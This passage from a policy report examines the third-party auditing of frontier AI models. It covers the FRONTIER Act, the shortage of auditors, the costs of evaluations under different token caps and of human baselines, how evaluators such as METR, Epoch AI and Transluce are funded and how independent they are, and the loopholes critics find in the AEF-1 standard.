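These state rules could be short-lived. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties for catastrophic risk, and gives the Illinois law as an example of such duties. This might ease the strain on auditors, since one federal audit would take fewer specialists than separate audits for several states. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then underfunded the licensing office, there could be less auditing than before.

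Europe's code of practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators free access to models that may pose systemic risks, according to Fortune (2026). Free access saves evaluators the large cost of tokens but doesn't pay their staff. The code also excuses developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators reduces the amount of testing done under the code.

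### How many auditors this would take

The FRONTIER Act would create steady work for a fairly small number of highly skilled people. If the six companies that signed the White House accord all met the Act's higher threshold, they would need at least twelve IVO reports and six compliance audits a year. A team of six at each company, like METR's at Anthropic, would require 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in July. Adding similar teams for biology and for hacking would bring the total to 108, about the size of AISI's technical staff.

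For a new profession, 108 people is not many. Accounting firms routinely hire that many graduates. But few people can do this work yet, and accreditation wouldn't train more of them, though it would show developers which auditors are competent.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argue that "the missing piece isn't technical talent" but a system that requires and rewards outside evaluation. They say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, and that engineers and security researchers would move into the market if the law created one.

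The first half of this is hard to reconcile with Beth Barnes's trouble hiring for METR, which is on Freedman and Hadfield's list. The shortage isn't new. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents said there weren't enough people to evaluate AI systems (NTIA, 2024).

The second half of the argument is more convincing, since people will train for a job that the law guarantees. Freedman and Hadfield's view may well hold for 2030 but not for 2027.

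The bill seems designed to allow for a shortage of auditors. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for a client. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, such as virologists, instead of employing them. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs to meet demand. However, a single IVO with room for one client would start the waiting period for every very large developer, and the others might then have nobody to hire.

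### The firms that sell audits

The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes an emerging commercial auditing industry with OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, and asks whether auditors can stay independent of the companies that pay them.

The largest entrant is Accenture, a consulting firm with more than 700,000 employees, which could staff a project of almost any size. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation in September. But in December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. In its open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture does not meet.

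Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works mostly for defence and intelligence agencies, would have a different advantage, because many of its employees already hold security clearances. Irregular, EquiStamp and Apollo Research are much smaller but know frontier models far better.

Traditional assurance firms are another source of staff. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people might attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks an audit needs both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai has an obvious interest in a role for firms like Schellman, but the division of labour makes sense.

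The proposal also fits the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check quite well. An experienced assurance firm could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, told its board about the results and restricted access to the model's weights. Specialists such as METR or SecureBio are needed only to judge whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model. If general auditors took over the compliance work, these scarce specialists would have more time to do that.

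The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC have a new product that pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of a firm's data controls, with a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents. Retesting takes place every quarter, which is frequent by the standards of ordinary auditing, but OpenAI and Anthropic would typically release about three flagship models between tests.

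### Whether lenient auditors would win

Desai mainly objects that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or who may carry them out. One developer could keep its promise with a thorough audit and another with a narrow check by the firm that helped design its safeguards, and customers might not be able to tell the difference.

In a market like that, a lenient auditor has an advantage because it is cheaper and less likely to delay a release. One commenter told the NTIA that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company can show a favourable report to customers, regulators and perhaps a court.

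Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that an IVO could lose its licence. Fathom praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods while allowing the government to revoke a licence if a verifier's work is inadequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. This is an advantage because tests go out of date within months, and a statute that named METR's hardest software tasks from the spring would already be useless.

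The threat to revoke a licence works best when bad audits come to light quickly. When a restaurant inspector does a bad job, diners can get sick within days. The FRONTIER Act covers harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a careless IVO could go for years without one. The bill also allows revocation on other grounds, such as obsolete methods or a failure to follow the IVO's own plan, but officials would need technical staff to spot these. Licensed IVOs would be protected from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms would enter the market without that protection, but the risk of being sued gives financial auditors a reason to be careful that IVOs would lack.

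The clearinghouse deals with leniency more directly, because auditors can't attract clients by being lenient if clients don't choose their auditors. But the clearinghouse would still have to set the minimum standards, and developers' fees would fund it. According to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, only neutral, non-industry money should fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Congress could follow this advice by paying for the standards itself and using fees only for the audits.

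Neutral assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only two organisations could assess how much a model helps with biological weapons, and one had recently worked for the developer, the clearinghouse would have to assign the other. A shortage of auditors would also make it harder to revoke a licence. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts, four other large accounting firms could take over its clients. Supporters of audits often cite the collapse as proof that auditors have to protect their reputations, but if there were only two or three competent IVOs, officials would hesitate to close one, and that IVO would know it. The money that the Federation of American Scientists' proposal sets aside for new auditors may therefore do more to raise standards than the accreditation exam.

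## What it costs to test one release

Whether its money comes from fees, grants or taxes, an evaluator has to pay to run the model, build the tasks, have skilled people attempt them for comparison, employ specialists who can interpret the results, and keep everything secure. The cost of running the model recurs with every release, but an evaluator can reuse the tasks and human baselines on several models until the tasks become too easy.

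### Running the model

The cost of running a test depends on four numbers:

running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

For example, running 100 tasks five times each, at 1 million tokens per attempt and $5 per million tokens, would cost $2,500. The number of tokens per attempt and the price per token both vary enormously. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, cost $15 per million tokens it read and $75 per million it wrote, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents and 40 cents.

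The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. That is about $1.84 per attempt, but some tests were very expensive. Running one agent through all of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829 before caching, which lowers the price of having a model reread the same text.

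Much of the variation in cost comes from the software that turns a model into an agent. In a separate $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably give better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent got 40% of the tasks right for $1,577, and another, using a different model, got 42% for $171. An evaluator that picks a poor set-up can therefore waste most of its compute and still underestimate the model.

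The Princeton team ran each combination of model and benchmark only once. Eight repetitions would have cost about $320,000, but a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed all eight times. The team has paused its tests of new models to work on this problem.

Some tests need hardware as well as tokens. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, using a graphics processor for 12 hours on each. A complete evaluation costs about $9,500, including roughly $1,300 for a second model to grade the work. All these prices are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a better guide to relative costs than to the cost of testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

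### What a low token limit misses

The easiest way to save money is to stop each attempt after a set number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when the institute raised that cap on its hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. (These horizons are for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.)

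Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million can make a test 20 times as expensive. At $5 per million tokens, the maximum cost rises from $12.50 to $250. But a criminal who wants to break into a company can afford $250, so a test with the lower cap leaves out many realistic attackers and gives a badly misleading result.

Low caps do the most damage on long tasks. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, and looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly:

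tokens needed = k × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1

The constant k sets the scale. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 60% more if b is 0.7. Either way, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, an attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

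Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the lower cap to about 4 hours at the higher one. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator that kept its cap fixed to compare models fairly would therefore underestimate how fast they were improving.

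The effect is much weaker on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results behind AISI's summary. It reports tests of six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows how much the average score rose with a larger token budget than testers typically use.

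| Benchmark | Typical budget per attempt | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

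The gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because the usual budgets are already large. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question usually can't do that. An evaluator with few tokens should probably use them for hacking tests, and rely more on experts' time when testing models on written biology questions.

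AISI's test setup may also exaggerate how much extra compute would help an ordinary user. In half the attempts on the five benchmarks, the software marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The hacking tests gave similar feedback, but this is realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

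By contrast, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the gains from longer attempts level off across ten leading models. When a model makes several attempts in parallel, it may produce a good answer but fail to choose it. However, the study left out methods that compress an agent's earlier work to make room for more, and AISI used one of those methods. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and AISI's evidence is more relevant to hacking.

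### Building the tasks

A hard test can cost a lot before anyone runs a model on it. Chris Canal told Axios that the unpublished software flaws EquiStamp would need for its harder hacking benchmark can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Each flaw would lose much of its value as a test once someone published it, because later models could learn about it in training.

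One AI company told Canal not to worry, since its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would be searching for weaknesses in software that people use, which is a concern after the Hugging Face break-in.

Other kinds of test are cheaper to build. Epoch AI received $200,000 in January 2025 for the pilot of a new benchmark, according to its *Funders* page. The money was for tokens, people to label data, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries, according to Manifund, the website that handled the grant. It paid only for the pilot, which might lead to a larger project.

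### Timing skilled people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Around that time, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertisement offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At the basic rate, those hours would have cost about $253,000.

In the two collections with the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR bases a task's length on how long the successful attempts took, so it needed nearly two attempts, on average, for each usable time.

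Longer tasks make all of this more expensive. At $100 an hour each, three people cost $300 for a one-hour task and $8,100 for a 27-hour task. An attempt may also fail after several days of paid work. Good engineers are presumably harder to recruit for most of a working week than for an evening.

METR has had to move towards these longer tasks because the short ones have become too easy for the models. Its original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

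Measuring a 27-hour horizon requires some tasks much longer than 27 hours, because the evaluator has to see where the model starts to fail. Paying three people $100 an hour to set a baseline on one 100-hour task would cost $30,000. If models' horizons double, the cost of timing people on suitably long tasks roughly doubles, even if wages and the number of tasks stay the same.

An evaluator can save money by estimating how long a task would take a person, as METR's researchers did for 21 tasks in the original study, or by hiring fewer people per task. Both make the result less certain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler estimated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, models' horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would turn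 a 27-hour horizon into about 12 or 62 hours.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times could lower recent models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. These errors may partly cancel out, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

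Estimates of the rate of progress are more reliable than estimates of the level of ability. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Cheap baselines may therefore be good enough for forecasting, but they are a much weaker basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because that decision depends on the model's level of ability.

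Paying people less can also distort the results. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour in an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they believe the lower rate affected who took part. A bigger problem was that some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Human baselines could have the same problem, since an engineer who uses AI agents every day may want a lot more than $100 an hour to spend 27 hours without them.

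### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps people, but it needs enough participants to compare two groups. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of one fairly cheap design. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants then had eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

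Since every participant had an AI model, METR didn't have to find people willing to work without one. But this design measures only the improvement from one model to the next, so a government can't use it to learn how much more dangerous someone with Fable 5 is than someone with a textbook and a search engine.

Paying 40 participants $100 an hour for an eight-hour trial, for example, would cost $32,000. A laboratory trial in biology would probably cost far more, because cells take time to grow and novices need supervision. Paying 40 novices $50 an hour for four weeks of full-time work would cost $320,000, not including the laboratory, supplies or instructors.

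### Specialists and security

Specialists' time can cost as much as a large experiment. At the salaries METR advertised in March, the roughly 27 person-weeks it spent studying research at Anthropic would cost about $148,000 to $261,000. A smaller assessment by four specialists over three weeks would cost $66,000 to $116,000. These figures exclude pensions, management and offices.

The cost of security is harder to assign to one release. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

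An evaluator needs most of these protections whether it tests one model a year or ten. So the cost per release is highest for small organisations, which gives university teams another reason to wait until a model is on sale.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. An evaluator wants 50 software tasks that each take a skilled person 27 hours. Three people attempt each task, at $100 an hour:

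50 tasks × 27 hours × 3 people × $100 = $405,000

The evaluator then gives a new model five attempts at each task. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, the two caps from AISI's hacking tests would give these totals:

| | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human baselines | $405,000 | $405,000 |
| Running the model, at most | $3,125 | $62,500 |
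| Total | $408,125 | $467,500 |

The running costs are maximums, since some attempts will finish early. The totals exclude the costs of task design, specialists and security.

Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for compute in July 2026. The grant is larger than either total, but most of the money in this example goes to people. If Epoch spent the whole grant on this test at the higher cap, it could cover nine models, about as many as the flagships OpenAI and Anthropic released during the year. It would still need separate funding for the baselines.

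The baselines could easily cost more than $405,000. If only about half the attempts succeeded, as in METR's original study, the evaluator would need about six people per task to get three usable times, which would cost $810,000. The evaluator could reuse the baselines, and $405,000 spread over eight releases is about $51,000 per release, compared with more than $200,000 if spread over two. But METR's experience with Claude Mythos 5 suggests that even hard tasks can become too easy quite quickly, which would limit reuse.

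The token cap could also be too low. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, AISI's formula gives between 20 million and 54 million for a 27-hour task, counting only the successful attempt that uses the fewest tokens. AISI also says an agent can use billions of tokens to do a week of human work, more than the formula suggests. On MirrorCode, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. With a cap that high, running the example model could cost up to $1.25 million, about three times as much as the baselines.

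An evaluator that needed new baselines for each of eight releases would spend about $3.7 million on software tasks alone at the 50-million cap, which is more than a third of CAISI's yearly budget.

### What free tokens cover

Free tokens from a developer cover the cost of running its model. At the 50-million-token cap, they would save the evaluator in the example up to $62,500, or about 13% of the total. At 1 billion tokens per attempt, they would save about three-quarters of the total. They matter most to evaluators who follow AISI's advice and test with large token budgets.

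Evaluators may still struggle to use a generous allowance in time. The 50-million-token version of the test could take almost nine days at a rate limit of one million tokens a minute, even if no other evaluator shared the connection.

The evaluator still has to pay the people who set the baselines and the staff who read the results. It may also need another company's model for comparison or marking, and tokens for one developer's models can't be used on another's. Tests in which an agent trains models also require graphics processors. METR's RE-Bench, for instance, gives an agent up to eight hours on each of seven research problems, with one to six high-end processors. One pass through all seven costs roughly $140 to $840 in processor time, which is affordable, but repeating the attempts and testing several agents multiplies the cost.

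### Where cheaper tests work

Smaller test sets work well for simple questions and answers. A method called tinyBenchmarks cut one general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Other researchers reduced the compute for Stanford's HELM benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Most of the questions they removed had added little information about which model was better.

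Agent tests can't be shortened nearly as much. The best method described in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* keeps only tasks that agents have solved between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It preserves the ranking of agents, so it is useful for a leaderboard. But it has a serious flaw for safety testing because it removes the hardest tasks, which an evaluator needs to find out whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't.

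Evaluators can also save money by testing only part of the task. A version of PaperBench that asks agents to write code but doesn't run it costs less than half as much as the full test. That may be enough to compare how well agents program, but an agent that can get an experiment to work could pose very different risks from one that only writes plausible code.

Evaluators could also save money by reusing each other's results. The Every Eval Ever project gives them a common format for sharing detailed records of their tests. This helps most with models that are already released, because before a release there may be no earlier results to reuse, and confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from sharing new ones.

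For human baselines, a competition may be cheaper than hiring people one by one. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* describes a $70,000 grant that covered a tournament Epoch AI planned, in which mathematicians would attempt some of the FrontierMath problems, as well as other improvements. A tournament suits problems that people can attempt in a day and might enjoy, but it would be much harder to attract people to one with 27-hour software tasks.

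AISI is trying to use cheap runs to predict how a model would do with a much larger budget. It also wants to find the smallest budget that gives a useful answer, by raising the budget until a model stops solving new tasks. That could save a lot of money on weaker models, but with strong ones the evaluator may run out of money before reaching that point. On AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

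## Who pays outside evaluators, and whether it affects their findings

Free tokens lower the cost of running a model, but evaluators still have to pay their staff. Most outside evaluators get that money from a few philanthropists, a government, or the developers whose models they test.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. It classes 68% of the 519 evaluations as internal to the developers, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from a developer they help to evaluate.

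Most funding for outside evaluators comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if money reached evaluators at random. Some concentration would be likely even then, because there are few funders and evaluators.

The 68% figure is only a rough guide to who does the work because it is based on the number of evaluations, so a quick automated benchmark can count as much as several weeks of expert probing. Developers also decide which outside tests to cite in their system cards, and some of METR's work appears only in its own reports.

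A bigger problem is that the map can show only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they disclose different things. METR names many of its supporters but doesn't list how much each one gave. Its confidentiality policy sorts sensitive information, including information about funding, into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Epoch AI publishes exact amounts, but only for donations of $70,000 or more, and it doesn't publish the prices of its contracts. Pooled funds, which combine donations from many people, can hide the original donors.

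Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of METR's budget comes from its largest donor. That share would be more useful to know than the full list of donors, because an evaluator with ten equal donors would lose only a tenth of its donations if it upset one of them.

### METR, Epoch AI and Transluce

METR got its first large grant, about $17 million, through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. At the salaries METR advertised in March 2026, that would pay 35 people for between a year and 20 months. METR's other supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from the free tokens.

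METR used to accept some donations from people who worked for AI developers. It now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company. The words "at the direction of" cover donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that pay out on the donor's advice. Wealthy people often give through these funds, so a ban on personal gifts alone would have been easy to get around.

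The ban could cost METR one of the largest new sources of donations in its field, because many of Anthropic's employees care about AI safety and will have a lot to give once they can sell their shares. The potential size of those donations is also a good reason for the ban, since METR would find it harder to criticise Anthropic if it relied on Anthropic's staff for a large part of its income. As worded, though, the ban doesn't seem to cover investors or former employees who kept their shares.

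Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, depends much more visibly on one donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Of the roughly $50.1 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI lists amounts, $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 it gave Epoch AI $22,732,096. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to an *AI safety funder bulletin* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

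Epoch AI gets money from both donors and AI developers. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise companies, and it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also means that an organisation measuring AI progress profits when investors become more excited about AI.

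Transluce discloses what share of its revenue comes from AI developers' employees, a figure that METR and Epoch AI leave out. In 2025, 6% came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves. The policy allows Transluce to charge developers for evaluations, but it had not done so by November 2026.

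| Evaluator | Main income | Support from developers or their staff | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Free tokens; no company funding or employee donations | Names of many supporters |
| Epoch AI | Grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Names and amounts for larger donations; names of larger clients |
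| Transluce | Donations make up at least 38% | 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | Share of revenue from developers and their employees |

Transluce's income shows why it is hard to predict how money might influence an evaluator's findings. Employees of OpenAI's main competitor provided almost a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Transluce as one of its embedded assessors. A harsh report on OpenAI might please those donors because it would embarrass a competitor, but it might also worry them if it led to new rules for every developer.

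### The case for relying on donors

METR says it relies on donations because independent funding has been "crucial" for pursuing the most promising research and setting standards for evidence about AI risks, and because it helps keep the research accurate.

A developer will pay to learn about its own model, but it has little reason to pay for a public chart comparing that model with its competitors' or for a critique of its own risk report. METR's time-horizon measurements became widely known even though no client needed them to release a product.

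An evaluator's findings may be more accurate if it doesn't lose income when a developer stops working with it, because it can report bad news more freely. METR's record in 2026 fits this argument. It criticised the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, and later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic kept working with METR, so a paid evaluator might have reported the same findings without losing income, but it would have had to worry about that risk first.

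An evaluator funded by donations can still depend on the company it evaluates. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in that company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding meets the financial condition, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Claude model, and it uses a lot of free tokens.

Donors can also be unreliable. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Epoch AI's finances show the unpredictability, since one decision at Coefficient Giving could remove most of its donations. A pooled fund or the proposed federal clearinghouse would spread the risk by collecting fees from many developers.

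### The objection that the donors have ties to AI companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that philanthropic funding for evaluators mostly creates an appearance of independence. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, with staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bak-Coleman compares this arrangement to a hypothetical charity, funded by investors in BP and Shell, that pays for evaluators of those companies.

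Some of Anthropic's early investors are also behind organizations that have funded outside evaluators. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors. Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both METR and Epoch AI. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also supported both.

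Whether any influence passes along the chain is much less clear. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, so the best-known link is weaker there than at Epoch AI. A billionaire who plans to give away a fortune also gains little personally from a lenient report on Claude. Bak-Coleman expects this reply, and also the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the personal gain, but if the charity keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on how well the AI company does.

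Bak-Coleman answers that public trust matters as well as actual influence, and METR's own policy supports this. Under that policy, staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Some people clearly would, but the test doesn't establish how many, or whether they would have more trust in an evaluator paid by a developer or a government.

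### Personal ties

Some of the criticism concerns personal ties more than money. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR published its report on 26 August, which supports that account, but people often discuss a board seat for some time before accepting it.

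Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Under a similar standard, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

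*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small number of specialised private evaluators, so there may be nobody to take over if one of them withdraws. When someone has a conflict of interest, removing that person from an assessment is usually more practical than removing the whole organisation. A conflict that comes from a marriage is easier to handle than one that comes from several old friendships, because it is clear who is involved.

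The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators will go easy on an industry that made their donors rich, while critics of effective altruism tend to worry that the movement exaggerates the danger from AI. Both pressures may exist. They could partly cancel out in a single report, but not in the choice of what to study, since a donor who worries mainly about catastrophe will fund tests for catastrophe.

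### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations, published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators are largely writing rules for themselves. People involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after the first essay. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* by listing alleged loopholes in the standard.

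Section 2.2 of the standard bars the developer of the model under test (the "system provider") from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers particular kinds.

The checklist's clearest loophole is in its question about jobs, which is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Taken literally, this leaves out someone who quit the developer last month, recently consulted for it or has a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman is right about the wording, and other fields do better. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

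Bak-Coleman gives examples from METR's reports. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, even though one team member had been discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman could cite this only because METR had disclosed the discussions in the same report. In a second, more damaging example, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's spring report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

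Asking about the past four years would fix most of this with little effort. The answers should be disclosed but shouldn't trigger an automatic ban, because evaluators need people who have worked at developers and can't easily replace them. OpenAI has gone somewhat further with its embedded assessors, since its protocols provide for cool-off periods as well as conflict disclosures.

Bak-Coleman also argues that section 2.2 mentions only the developer of the model under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI without breaking that section. The text supports this reading, although another part of the standard would require the evaluator to disclose Anthropic's equity. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls it.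 The Forum's September letter already had better wording, that evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would also cover a competitor.

Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. Transluce's policy is similar, and at a minimum it bars anyone with a significant financial interest of that kind from evaluating the company. Such a rule could miss a sister's shares, or a spouse's seat on a developer's board if it came without shares. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still cover both, but it relies on the evaluator to recognise them.

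The allegation that matters most for funding is Bak-Coleman's claim that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy, which follows AEF-1, for example, counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if that person worked for a developer when the money arrived. Someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a week later would not count, and neither would an outside investor. Evaluators could ask their biggest donors to declare any large holdings in AI developers. Epoch AI could cover almost all the donations it lists by asking only Coefficient Giving.

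Finally, Bak-Coleman argues, correctly, that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage, though no disclosure form could. The AI Evaluator Forum asked companies in its September letter not to retaliate, but acknowledged that "far more work will be necessary". Official rules might eventually help, and the EU AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

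### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

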